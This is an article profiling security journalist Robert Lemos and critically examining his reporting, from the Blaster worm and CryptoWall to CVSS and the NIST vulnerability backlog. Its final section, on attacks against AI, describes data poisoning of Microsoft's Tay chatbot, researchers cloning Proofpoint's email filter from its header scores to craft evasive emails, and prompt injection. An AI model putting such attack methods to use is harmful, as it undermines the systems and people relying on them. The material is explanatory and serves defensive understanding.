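# Robert Lemos: a security journalist's career from ZDNet to Dark Reading

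## Early reporting at ZDNet, CNET News.com and SecurityFocus

Robert Lemos is an American technology journalist who has covered computer security since the late 1990s. Before that he was a research engineer. According to TechBeacon, a site for software professionals to which he has contributed, he started at the technology news site ZDNet in 1997 and then moved to CNET News.com. He next worked for SecurityFocus, a computer security portal with its own news pages. After that he worked mostly as a freelancer for many outlets, and he now writes for Dark Reading, a security news site.

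In the early part of that outline, only Lemos's start at ZDNet and his award-winning 2003 coverage of the Blaster worm for CNET News.com have firm dates. His published biographies don't give the year he moved from ZDNet to CNET News.com or the year he left. Dark Reading's *Robert Lemos, Contributing Writer*, eWeek's *Robert Lemos* and SC Magazine's *Cybersecurity Journalist* all mention his engineering background without naming an employer or a field. The last is the guest page for episode 689 of the podcast Paul's Security Weekly, whose hosts booked Lemos to talk about how he got his start.

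### Security news around 2000

Security reporters often write about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer without a user's help. Science News' *Squashing Worms* contrasts worms with viruses, which need a person to do something, such as open an attachment. Worms get in through vulnerabilities in the operating system, so network administrators have to fix their computers before a worm reaches them.

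Reporters rarely got this kind of news first. Researchers and administrators shared it on public mailing lists, antivirus companies posted technical descriptions as they analyzed a sample, and news sites picked the story up from there, often the same day. The first day of Blaster, 11 August 2003, roughly followed this pattern. Ahmad (2003), in *New Windows DCOM Worm*, forwarded a warning to Bugtraq, a mailing list about newly found flaws, at 2:49 in the afternoon, US mountain time. The subject line already included the worm's filename, msblast.exe. A blogger called Xiven (2003) was counting connection attempts on the network port the worm used, and saw the hourly rate rise from 43.5 to 64.5 in about an hour. Xiven's next update passed on findings from the antivirus company Symantec about the worm's planned attack and how to remove it. Links to stories from the BBC, CNET News.com and CNN came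 only in the update after that.

So an administrator who read the lists hardly needed a news site for the technical basics. A reporter could add a wider view by calling the vendor, affected companies and the people who ran sensors. *Worm Exploits RPC Flaw in Windows* (Fisher, 2003), a first-day story for eWeek, shows how limited that view could be under deadline. Unnamed experts told Fisher that traffic had jumped but networks were holding up, and the details about the worm's file came from Dshield.org, a site run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

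Mailing lists and newsletters recirculated published stories. InfoSec News, another mailing list, sent Fisher's whole article to its subscribers early the next morning. SANS's *NewsBites* (2003) summarized the week's coverage in a sentence or two per item, with links. DuFresne (2003), in *New worm*, forwarded a ZDNet newsletter to the Full Disclosure mailing list. The newsletter's lead item was a column from CNET News.com, so Lemos's first two outlets were sharing material by then. Readers got security news quickly and for free this way, but the copies often omitted the reporter's name, which makes it hard now to tell who wrote each story.

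CNET News.com was a big operation by the standards of the web. In *CNET News.com*, a 2006 page for advertisers, CNET Networks promised breaking news around the clock and more than 40 stories a day, from a San Francisco newsroom with bureaus in Boston, New York, Washington, Asia and Europe. That is marketing copy, but other journalists also respected the site. Adweek (2004) reported that it won the National Magazine Award for general excellence online that year.

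### The Blaster worm

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published a security bulletin and a patch for a Windows vulnerability that the research group Last Stage of Delirium had found. The flaw was in Remote Procedure Call, the service that lets a program on one computer send requests to a program on another. It was a buffer overrun, meaning the service accepted more data than it had set aside room for, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory, where an attacker could put instructions for the computer to run. Nobody had yet published a way to exploit it. The researcher HD Moore posted working code on 26 July, and 16 days later someone released a worm that included parts of that code. Security experts had been expecting a worm since the bulletin, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). Symantec and Sophos called it Blaster, McAfee and F-Secure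 called it Lovsan, and CNET News.com called it MSBlast.

The worm spread without anyone having to open an email or visit a web page. Each infected computer generated a starting address, 40 percent of the time from its own neighbourhood of about 65,000 internet addresses and otherwise at random. It then tried addresses in order from there, 20 at a time, indefinitely. When a computer answered on port 135, the worm sent it the oversized request. CERT/CC (2003), the US coordination centre for security incidents, listed four affected versions of Windows, but the attack needed different settings for different versions, and the worm carried settings for only Windows XP and Windows 2000. It used the XP settings 80 percent of the time. If the request worked, it opened a back door through which the attacking computer made the new victim fetch and run msblast.exe. The victim then began scanning too.

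Researchers monitoring a block of some 16 million unused addresses, where nearly any traffic is a sign of trouble, saw the worm's activity double about every nine minutes in the first hours. It peaked at nearly 15,000 scanning addresses in a single hour. The numbers started to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, and for about four days they halved roughly every 12 hours as people patched or unplugged their machines.

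Most of Blaster's damage came from clogged networks and the clean-up; the worm did not destroy files. Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration closed all its offices at noon on the second day. eWeek's *Computer Infection Snarls Global Networks* also reported that the worm affected about 20,000 customers of the Swedish internet provider TeliaSonera and infected machines at the carmaker BMW, whose spokesman said production had not suffered. The worm's author had programmed infected machines to flood windowsupdate.com, an address for Microsoft's patch site, from 16 August. This worried people most, but the attack came to nothing. *Windows Update Site Withstands Blaster* (Fisher, 2003) reported that Microsoft stopped using that address. Automatic updates already ran through a different one.

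CNET News.com covered the worm on the first day. Xiven's list preserves three headlines from 11 August. The BBC and CNN headlines were about how quickly the worm was spreading, while CNET's, "Flaw in Windows worm tips off defenders", focused on a mistake in the worm and what it revealed to the people trying to stop it. CNET's angle was more technical and probably more useful to anyone running a network that afternoon. The list has no bylines, so it doesn't show whether Lemos wrote the story.

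By 14 August the site was also running opinion pieces. CNET's Charles Cooper wrote in a column, which ZDNet's newsletter picked up, that Microsoft had run out of excuses after two decades of leaky software. But the patch had been available for 26 days when Blaster appeared, and the worm infected only unpatched computers. After every big worm of the period, people argued about how much to blame Microsoft and how much to blame those who hadn't installed the patch.

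CNET News.com published its most consequential story about Blaster almost eight months later, in April 2004, when it reported that the worm had infected at least 8 million computers. *Blaster Worm Update* (2003), from the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, had put the number at more than 150,000 in the first week, with the true total probably much higher. CNET's figure was about 14 times the 572,458 infected addresses that Symantec counted later in August 2003.

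Microsoft gave the new number directly to CNET News.com. In January the company had released a tool that cleaned infected computers, and it could count the machines that used it. HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004), an excerpt on a security conference's news page, gives both figures behind the story. More than 16 million of the computers that connected to Windows Update had the worm, and Microsoft offered them the patch and the tool. The offer was accepted on about 8 million of them. The story cautiously led with the smaller figure, as "at least" 8 million. OODA Loop, a security news digest, carried nearly the same text by way of silicon.com, a sister site of CNET News.com. Neither copy names a reporter.

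The evidence was Microsoft's own count of the use of its product, which no outsider could check. But the count made the harm done through a Microsoft flaw look far worse than anyone had thought, and a company has little reason to invent a number like that. Storm Center and Symantec also counted machines whose traffic reached the open internet, while Microsoft counted machines that contacted it for updates. A computer behind an office firewall could carry the worm for months without showing up in Storm Center's or Symantec's counts.

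Later research did not resolve the discrepancy. The group that monitored unused addresses compared its records with firewall logs from tens of thousands of other devices and found that neither source had recorded any infection attempts from nearly 95 percent of the internet's networks. The researchers could not say whether those networks were filtering the worm's traffic or had few vulnerable machines. They also saw almost no drop in Blaster's scanning in January 2004, the month the tool came out, which is hard to reconcile with millions of cleaned computers. In August and September 2004, they still found the worm active on roughly 90,000 small networks. The 2003 counts were probably too low, but nobody outside Microsoft has been able to show whether 8 million is right.

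### The award

All the longer biographies of Lemos mention a prize for his coverage of the Blaster worm. TechBeacon and eWeek call it a Sigma Delta Chi award, the annual prize of the Society of Professional Journalists, for coverage of the worm "and its impact". Dark Reading and SC Magazine call it "Best Deadline Journalism (Online) in 2003" and count it among five journalism awards. These are almost certainly the name and category of the same prize.

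The award is dated 2003 for the year of the work, but the ceremony came later. TVTechnology's *SJP announces recipients of 2003 Sigma Delta Chi Awards* gives 9 July for the presentation, at the National Press Club in Washington. That must have been in 2004, since Blaster did not exist until August 2003. There were 49 winners from more than 1,350 entries. TVTechnology, a trade publication for broadcasters, named only the television winners, so its article does not confirm the online prize. An online category is plausible, because the Society of Professional Journalists' *2002 Sigma Delta Chi Award Honorees* and *2004 Sigma Delta Chi Award Honorees* both have online sections.

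It is less clear whether Lemos won alone. The biographies mention no colleagues, but biographies usually don't. A shared award would not be surprising. In both 2002 and 2004 the society gave its newspaper prizes for deadline reporting to whole staffs, including those of The Seattle Times and the Las Vegas Sun, and a newsroom would typically assign several people to a worm that broke out on a Monday and closed government offices on the Tuesday. The biographies also don't identify the winning stories, though a deadline prize for 2003 points to the August coverage and rules out the 8 million story, which ran the following April.

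### SecurityFocus

Lemos next wrote for SecurityFocus, which was much closer to the source of the news because it ran Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted security flaws. Oliver Friedrichs, Alfred Huger and Arthur Wong founded the company in San Mateo, California, in 1999, and that July it took over the list, which had been running from Brown University. Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq since 1996, became chief technology officer. The company also built a vulnerability database that much of the industry used for reference, and DeepSight, a paid service that warned customers of attacks as they developed. Its site published news and columns, by the hacker-turned-journalist Kevin Poulsen among others, and could report on a flaw the same day someone posted it to Bugtraq.

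Symantec completed its purchase of SecurityFocus in August 2002, a year before Blaster, and by the time the worm struck the two companies' roles overlapped. Ahmad sent the Bugtraq warning from a SecurityFocus address and signed it as a Symantec employee. Symantec's count of 572,458 infections came from DeepSight. Lemos was at CNET News.com at the time. When he later joined SecurityFocus, he was working for a news site owned by an antivirus company whose products were a regular subject of security reporting. That is an obvious conflict of interest for any reporter, whether or not it ever affected a story.

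Lemos's title and dates at SecurityFocus are harder to establish. TechBeacon, Dark Reading, eWeek and SC Magazine all leave the site off their lists of his outlets. SecurityFocus was still producing news in the spring of 2008. SANS's *NewsBites* (2008), from 16 May, links to one of its stories, without naming the reporter, in an item about a surge in attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a standard way of logging in to a computer remotely. One monitoring site had logged close to 10,000 such attacks on a single Monday, up from the usual 2,000 or so, and some attackers were spreading their guesses across many hijacked machines to avoid setting off alarms.

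Symantec gradually moved the site's news onto its own pages. Bugtraq and the database lasted longer. Public updates to the database stopped in July 2019, and the consulting firm Accenture took over what remained of SecurityFocus in 2020. In August 2026 the security researcher Jonathan Brossard bought the SecurityFocus and Bugtraq names and restarted the mailing list, along with a second one for research on AI security.

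## Freelance work, data analysis and Dark Reading

By late 2013, Lemos was freelancing for eWeek, a news site for people who buy and run business technology. *NSS Labs Backs Global Bounty Program to Cut Software Flaw Prevalence* (20 December 2013) covered a proposal to buy up newly found vulnerabilities worldwide. He was still writing regularly for eWeek in autumn 2015, and his stories appeared there through 2017.

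Lemos later wrote for README, an online magazine from the security-testing company Synack. Its page for him lists 15 stories on subjects including hospital hacks, remote work and the online side of Russia's war in Ukraine. Judging by their topics, the stories date from roughly 2022 to 2024.

The evidence that Lemos worked for Ars Technica, MIT Technology Review, Wired News, Popular Science, Threatpost, PCWorld and ThirdCertainty comes from his biographies. An older TechBeacon biography lists the last two. There is no particular reason to doubt these claims, but the biographies share so much wording that they probably all draw on text Lemos supplied. They also give no dates or article titles.

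eWeek's biography credits Lemos with two honours from these years, as one of the SANS Institute's Top Cybersecurity Journalists in 2010 and again in 2014. If both count towards the five awards that Dark Reading mentions, then together with the Blaster prize they make three, and the other two remain unnamed.

Much of Lemos's work for eWeek consisted of quick reports on other people's research. Of ten of his stories that eWeek ran in spring 2017, at least six started from a report or data released by a security company. A freelancer on a daily beat can hardly avoid this, but the quality of such stories depends heavily on that of the company's data.

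### What a ransomware gang earned

CryptoWall was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In *Ransomware Operation Racked Up $325M in Damages, Security Firms Say* (2015), Lemos reported that the gang behind its third version had made an estimated $325 million or more. The estimate came from the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that had agreed to share data. Over 90 days, they pooled more than 4,000 samples of the malware, 800 addresses of servers that controlled it, and data on 400,000 attempted infections. They sorted the attacks into 49 campaigns.

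It is unclear whether the $325 million measures payments to the gang or the damage it caused. Lemos's first sentence treats the figure as money the gang took in, but the headline calls it damages. Palo Alto Networks, one of the alliance's founders, has "payments" in the title of its announcement, *Cyber Threat Alliance Cracks The Code On CryptoWall Crimeware* (2015). The two amounts can differ because a company that refuses to pay and spends a week rebuilding its computers still suffers damage.

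The arithmetic is odd too. Divided among 400,000 attempted infections, $325 million comes to more than $800 each, even counting the attempts that failed. Yet Lemos's follow-up put the average ransom at one bitcoin, which was worth only a few hundred dollars in 2015. So the alliance must have used something besides the attempts it detected. It may have followed money through the gang's Bitcoin wallets, which Derek Manky of Fortinet described to Lemos as four or five layers deep, or scaled up from its members' customers to everyone else. Lemos doesn't explain the method in the story. He interviewed only Manky and Rick Howard of Palo Alto Networks, who both worked for founding members, and Howard called the project "a proof of concept for us". Lemos could have asked an outside researcher how the sum was done.

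The follow-up, *CryptoWall Infections Fell Dramatically Over Past Year* (2016), reported that version 4 had earned about $18 million from November 2015 to June 2016. Per month, that is about a fourteenth of what the alliance had estimated for version 3. This time the method is easier to guess. The alliance had confirmed 36,114 victims, and $18 million is about $500 each, close to the price of a bitcoin, so it may have assumed that every victim paid.

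The alliance also counted 7.2 million attempted attacks, which makes the success rate 0.5 percent. Lemos compared this with a "double-digit" rate for the earlier version but added that the exact figure was unclear. His caution was warranted, because the 2015 story had reported attempted infections, while the 2016 one said version 3 had "hundreds of thousands of victims". Some of the fall may come from a change in what the alliance counted. In the three months to 19 May 2016, CryptoWall still made up 46 percent of the ransomware detected, just ahead of a newer rival, Locky, at 42 percent.

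### The price of a vulnerability

A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays to someone who finds and reports a vulnerability. Brokers also buy vulnerabilities, often as exploits (working methods of attack), and resell them to customers who may want to keep the flaws secret. In *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (2015), Lemos covered research suggesting that bounties work best for using up the supply of easy-to-find flaws. In *Bug Bounties Spike as Software Firms, Researchers Compete for Flaws* (2016), he covered hard-to-find flaws and whether software makers could match what brokers paid for them.

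Apple had just announced its first bug bounty, with a top prize of $200,000. Lemos pointed out that this applied only to the secure boot firmware, a small and well-defended part of the iPhone's software. The more general flaws that most attackers want would earn $50,000. Within a week, the broker Exodus Intelligence offered $500,000 for a remote attack on iPhones.

Lemos then listed prices from across the market. Google had paid an average of $2,700 per bounty in 2015. The broker Zerodium regularly offered $50,000 to $80,000 for an attack on a web browser and $100,000 for one on Android. It had also offered three $1 million prizes for iPhone attacks and reported that a team had claimed one of them. Lemos concluded that brokers paid at least ten times as much as software makers.

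Brokers paid more, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Google's average includes every minor flaw it rewarded that year, while the brokers' figures are advertised prices for finished attacks on the hardest targets. Comparing Apple's $50,000 with Exodus's $500,000 is fairer because Lemos described both as paying for the same level of compromise, and the factor of ten holds there.

Lemos interviewed two people with experience of buying software flaws. Brian Gorenc worked at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and passes them to the software makers. Adriel Desautels ran Netragard, which had brokered exploits until it emerged that one buyer, Hacking Team, had resold them to questionable governments. Desautels told Lemos that software makers had not been doing their job. Readers needed to know about Netragard's brokering to judge that remark, but Lemos mentioned it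 only near the end of the article.

### How a vulnerability gets its score

Companies can't patch everything at once, so they rank vulnerabilities, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 on how easily someone could attack it and how much harm would follow. Lemos wrote *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* for README after a new version of the system was released in November 2023. The article starts with the main problem, which is that too many flaws get a high score. More than 25,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2022, and over half had a base score of high or critical.

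The base score describes the flaw itself and is the same for everyone. Version 4.0 pushes companies to adjust it in two ways. A threat score accounts for whether attackers are already using the flaw or could copy published attack code. An environmental score reflects the company's own network, such as whether the affected machine is shielded from the internet. Two flaws with the same base score can then have very different adjusted scores, so the company knows which to fix first. Version 4.0 also has a measure for physical safety, meant for industrial equipment.

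An analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which TechBeacon summarized in a 2020 special report, shows why the base score is a poor guide. The researchers used data from 2002 to 2017 to test a policy of patching every vulnerability that scored 7 or higher. The policy would have covered 11,600 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, a little over half of all those exploited, but it would also have required patching 25,200 that nobody exploited.

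Lemos's sources doubted that companies would do the extra scoring. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys said that firms without enough staff would fall back on the supplier's score. Under the standard, a company that doesn't know whether a flaw affects an important machine should assume the worst, so a company that skips the work will keep seeing mostly high scores. Clint Merrill of the threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint estimated that as many as 20 percent of companies were still using version 2 of the standard, which was more than 15 years old.

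Within months, a more basic problem arose when the main public source of scores nearly stopped producing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database. Each publicly catalogued flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, and NIST's analysts add a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products. Most of that work stopped in mid-February 2024. Axios' *A top cyber research agency slowed work on crucial security database* (2024) reported the slowdown on 26 March. README's *NIST vulnerability bottleneck underscores fragility of software security*, by Lemos, followed in April or soon after and asked how everyone else should respond.

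Lemos cited the database's own dashboard, where the share of flaws without a verified score rose sharply from mid-February. He also compared two vulnerabilities from early 2024, one scored in late February and the other still unscored. NIST blamed its budget and the end of a contractor's work, among other things.

In interviews about alternatives to NIST's database, Oliver Chang of Google argued for several linked databases, with people close to each open-source project handling its flaws. Google runs one such database, so Chang was partly recommending his own team's work. Josh Bressers of the security firm Anchore pointed out that the US government's approval programme for cloud services requires data from NIST's database, so a company couldn't just switch to another source, however good.

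At the time, NIST was promising a consortium to share the load, and Lemos cited a programme manager who expected it to be running within two weeks. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would analyse only vulnerabilities that met certain priorities, and that it had never cleared the backlog that had built up since early 2024. It had processed a record of nearly 42,000 identifiers in 2025, but submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation submitting a flaw had already provided one. Bressers had told Lemos that the growth would "crush everyone" unless organisations cooperated, a prediction that proved roughly correct for NIST.

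### Counting vulnerabilities

According to his Dark Reading biography, Lemos uses the programming languages Python and R to analyse trends, such as the shortage of cybersecurity workers and annual changes in vulnerabilities. *Uncertainty hits the cybersecurity jobs market*, his README story about the workforce, described workers facing layoffs and more difficult hiring despite forecasts of healthy demand.

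In 2017 eWeek published a Lemos report that the National Vulnerability Database had already recorded more than 13,400 flaws that year, over twice as many as before. In the README article on NIST, Lemos explained that the jump came from a change in who could assign CVE identifiers, not from a sudden decline in software quality. Until 2016 few organisations could assign them, and reports waited in a queue. Then MITRE, the non-profit that manages the system, let many more take part. The number of these organisations rose from 22 in 2016 to 114 in 2020 and nearly 370 by 2024. The number of identifiers more than doubled in the first year and then grew by 5 to 25 percent annually, reaching more than 28,800 in 2023.

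The method is to count the identifiers for each year and compare them with the number of organisations that can issue them. TechBeacon's 2020 report does the same at much greater length and makes the reasoning easier to follow, though it is unclear whether Lemos wrote it. The report also counts affected products, which rose from about 1,500 a year before 2005 to more than 6,600 in 2018 and 2019, with around 2.5 vulnerabilities per product. More reports came in because more products were being watched. The web-hosting program cPanel had no entries from 2010 to 2018 and then 321 in 2019. Its code can't have become so much worse in a year, so people must have started looking for vulnerabilities or reporting the ones they found.

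This explains the jump in 2017 well, but the later growth less well. The number of organisations more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, while yearly identifiers rose by only about two thirds between 2019 and 2023. The new organisations may mostly have been small, or other causes may have mattered more by then, but comparing the two trends can't settle which.

Jericho (2026) argued in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that CVE counts can't measure yearly growth at all, because neither MITRE nor NIST records when a flaw became public and the year in an identifier may differ from the year of disclosure. Jericho estimated that at least 4,000 of the identifiers published in 2025 did not represent distinct new vulnerabilities. Jericho wrote on behalf of VulnDB, a competing database, and has an interest in criticizing CVE counts, but the point about dates is correct and applies to every annual count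 above. The TechBeacon report acknowledged that the data also omit flaws without an identifier.

The number of CVEs has since grown faster than Lemos described. The Stack put the 2025 total at 48,185, about 67 percent more than in 2023. Two years of growth at 25 percent, the top of Lemos's range, would have added only 56 percent. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026, which the forecasters attributed to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

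### Dark Reading and work for clients

Dark Reading and two sister sites, ITPro Today and Data Center Knowledge, list Lemos as "Contributing Writer". His Bluesky profile gives his title as "senior cybersecurity correspondent". Both titles could be accurate, since contributing writers are usually not on staff and correspondents need not be. "Contributing Writer" is safer to cite because the publisher uses it.

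None of the biographies gives a date for Lemos's first Dark Reading story. eWeek's biography from the mid-2010s doesn't mention the site, but it also omits SecurityFocus, so the omission is weak evidence that he hadn't started there yet. SC Media's biography, which calls him a "Cybersecurity and Data Journalist", lists both Dark Reading and TechBeacon among the publications he writes for. It credits him with more than 25 years in journalism, which dates it to 2022 or later. Dark Reading covers new threats, vulnerabilities and data breaches for people who defend networks, and Lemos's coverage there has expanded to include attacks on AI systems.

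The Bluesky profile also lists report writing for technology and academic clients. Many freelancers do this work, which usually pays better than news. The risk is that a freelancer may end up covering a client or a client's competitor. Dark Reading's page for Lemos names no clients and has no disclosure statement. eWeek printed a notice with his stories saying that its content was editorially independent and that it might earn money from links to partners, but the notice did not cover freelancers' other work.

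A similar question was more obvious with README, because Synack sells security testing and was paying for journalism about security. Lemos quoted nobody from Synack and didn't mention its products, at least in the CVSS and NIST stories.

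## Reporting on efforts to classify attacks on AI, 2020 and 2024

Machine learning (ML) software derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. In 2014 Lemos covered it as a tool for defenders. *Researchers Use Automated Tools to Discover Malware Lineage* (Lemos, 2014), written for eWeek, described Cynomix, a service that matched a suspicious program to families of known malware. Antivirus companies needed such help because attackers had learned to produce variants quickly, and the testing lab AV-Test had counted more than 250 million of them.

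Cynomix analysed the fixed features of a program's file, its behaviour when it ran, its individual instructions and its metadata, then used machine learning to combine the results and group similar programs. Joshua Saxe of Invincea Labs, which built the service, told the Black Hat security conference that a malware author could beat one of these four methods but would find it much harder to beat them all. The designers therefore expected attackers to try to fool the software. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them, and six years later Lemos wrote about an attempt to catalogue the attacks.

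### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

MITRE, the non-profit that manages CVE identifiers, also runs ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (goals, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals, such as phishing). In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which applied the same layout to attacks on machine learning. Lemos covered it the following week in a Dark Reading article, *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*.

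Lemos called the matrix an extension of ATT&CK, though it was a separate table with the same structure. Microsoft explained in its announcement that security analysts already knew ATT&CK and wouldn't have to learn a new framework. It had also found that attackers mix ordinary hacking with techniques specific to ML.

MITRE's *Case Studies Page* includes a test in which Microsoft combined ordinary hacking with an attack on the model behind one of its own cloud services. The testers began with ordinary hacking, gathering information about the model and using a valid account to find the model file and its training data. They then searched offline for inputs that the model would get wrong and sent them to the live service, which also got them wrong.

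Lemos's first example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data, so a group of users coordinated to feed it abuse. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages and Microsoft had to withdraw it. This is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Lemos wrongly dated Tay's launch to May, but MITRE's case study links to a Microsoft post about the episode from 25 March.

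The second example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, hardly involved ML. Lemos wrote that an attacker had exploited a misconfiguration to get into some of the company's infrastructure and could have polluted its data. The person he called an attacker was Mossab Hussein, a security researcher. Clearview had put a password on its source code repository but let anyone register an account, and the repository contained keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE recorded that nobody had used adversarial ML techniques. Lemos presented the case as one end of a spectrum that starts with generic exploits, so it was fair to include it, but readers would have learned more if he had said who got in.

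For his third example, Lemos described an attack by Will Pearce and Nick Landers on the email filter of the security company Proofpoint, presented at a 2019 conference. He wrote that they extracted the filter's training data, but MITRE describes a simpler attack. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, and the two researchers collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They could then test emails against the copy without limit, and what they learned let them write malicious emails that got past the real filter. Training data extraction is a separate attack that affects other victims, and usually means querying a model so that it reproduces text it was trained on.

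All the people and organisations Lemos quoted had worked on the matrix. The most useful advice came from Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, who pointed out that companies using someone else's ML system don't need to know much about how it works to check whether their wider system tolerates its failures.

The most sceptical source was Charles Clancy, head of MITRE Labs, who said that AI typically isn't the first avenue for adversaries and that the power industry considers squirrels the greatest danger to the grid. Lemos attributed this to "an interview", which a reader would probably take to mean his own, but the same words appear in a question-and-answer piece that MITRE published about the launch, in which Bill Eidson interviewed Clancy. In that piece, Clancy had just said that the risks of AI are "often overstated". Lemos left that sentence out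 and instead made the milder claim that the risks were real but not the most common threats. Including it would have shown a disagreement between the two main partners, because Microsoft was complaining that analysts wrongly saw attacks on ML as futuristic.

### Three organisations out of 28

Lemos illustrated how unprepared companies were by reporting that only three of 28 surveyed by Microsoft thought they had the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for which Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person) at each organisation.

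Lemos correctly reported that three of the 28 organisations said they had the right tools, but the paper gives two different figures for those that said they did not. The introduction gives 25, while the findings give 22 because three government organisations never gave a satisfactory answer. Microsoft repeated the figure of 25 when it announced the matrix. The paper's tables of organisation types and most feared attacks also contain errors, as each adds up to 29 instead of 28.

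The 28 organisations, which Lemos called companies, included government bodies and non-profits. Most were in the United States or Europe, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none were startups. Because the sample favoured security-conscious organisations, it probably made industry look better prepared than it was, though 28 organisations are too few to measure by how much.

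The interviews also explain the result. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial ML. One analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on ML looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed popular ML toolkits already included protection against such attacks. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt most, perhaps because they remembered Tay.

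Siva Kumar and colleagues then proposed cataloguing attacks on ML, preferably by extending ATT&CK. Microsoft had published both the evidence of a need and, some months later, the matrix that met it. Lemos named Microsoft as the source of the survey but didn't mention the proposal. This matters less than it would for a product, since the matrix was free. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites later interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants, which, like Microsoft's survey, found low awareness among people who build ML systems.

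### Two maps of the risks

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are ML models trained on large amounts of text to produce text. By January 2024, companies were rushing to build LLMs into their products, and two groups had just published lists of the risks. Lemos covered both lists in his Dark Reading article *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024).

The first list came from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group that had also contributed to the Threat Matrix. BIML studies the design of a system and looks for weak points in each part, whether or not anyone has attacked them. In 2020 it found 78 risks in ML systems generally. According to BIML, the new report adapted that work to LLMs and listed 81 risks. Lemos's story appeared the day the report came out.

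BIML blamed 23 of the 81 risks on LLMs being black boxes. Customers don't know what data the vendor used or how it cleaned the data, and the vendor can check only a little of it because there is so much. Lemos wrote that this opacity was the root cause of "more than a quarter" of the risks (about 28 percent). But the figure depends on how BIML divided up its list, and one serious risk may outweigh ten trivial ones. BIML also picked out the ten risks it thought most important, which Lemos didn't mention. Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, a report on the same study, mentioned the ten and described the top one, "recursive pollution", in which an LLM's mistakes end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models, which repeat them.

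The second list came from NIST, the agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* to provide a common vocabulary for attacks. They separated predictive AI, which makes judgements such as whether an image shows a stop sign, from generative AI, which produces content. An attacker may want to make either kind unavailable, make it give wrong results or get private information out of it. NIST listed a fourth goal for attacks on generative AI, called abuse, in which the attacker repurposes the system, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

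Lemos's example of abuse was prompt injection that gets access to queries or resources. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is a method that an attacker can use for any of the four goals. Vassilev (2024) explained in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk given two months later, that NIST's scheme counts stealing information through connected systems as a privacy compromise. Confusing methods with goals was an easy mistake to make with a new vocabulary, but the vocabulary is largely meant to keep them separate.

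Lemos also cited NIST's count of research papers to show how fast the field was growing. NIST had counted more than 5,000 on the preprint site arXiv "in the last two years", compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020. According to Vassilev's slides, those two years were 2021 and 2022, so the figure was already a year old. By July 2024, Vassilev had counted more than 11,354 papers since 2021.

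### Regulation and its limits

Gary McGraw, a co-founder of BIML, told Lemos that regulators should set rules for the companies that make the underlying models, not for the users. Lemos introduced this by stating that government regulations "are needed" and named McGraw only at the end of the next sentence, so a hurried reader could mistake the opinion for Lemos's own.

The story doesn't explain what the rules would require. McGraw was more specific with Duo, saying vendors should have to list the data they had scraped from the internet. In an announcement carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy in *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, BIML also asked for openness about how models are built and work. McGraw had no patience with officials who hoped to solve the problem by hiring people to attack models and report the weaknesses.

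Apostol Vassilev, one of the NIST authors, told Lemos that practically all defences were "limited and incomplete", because someone will eventually find a prompt that gets around any set of rules. In his March talk, Vassilev cited mathematical results that, he argued, make the security problem intractable for AI as people now build it. Existing methods could offer, at best, "a measure of protection but not full immunity".

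Both men thought that a company buying an LLM couldn't make it safe by itself. Vassilev's argument, though, suggests a limit to McGraw's proposal. Disclosure might reveal bad training data, and it would help a hospital, say, decide whether to trust a model with patient records. But if no filter can stop every malicious prompt, even a model whose maker has disclosed everything is still open to prompt injection. Lemos could have asked each man about the other's view, which would have made a better story than two reports side by side.

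### Labels that keep changing

The labels for AI threats were still unsettled in January 2024 and have kept changing since. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, replaces "abuse" with "misuse". It also gives every attack an identifier, and prompt injection has the same number under all four goals, which should prevent the confusion in Lemos's story. New sections cover supply chains and agents, AI systems that can take actions by themselves. Vassilev had planned to update the taxonomy every year, and this edition took about 14 months.

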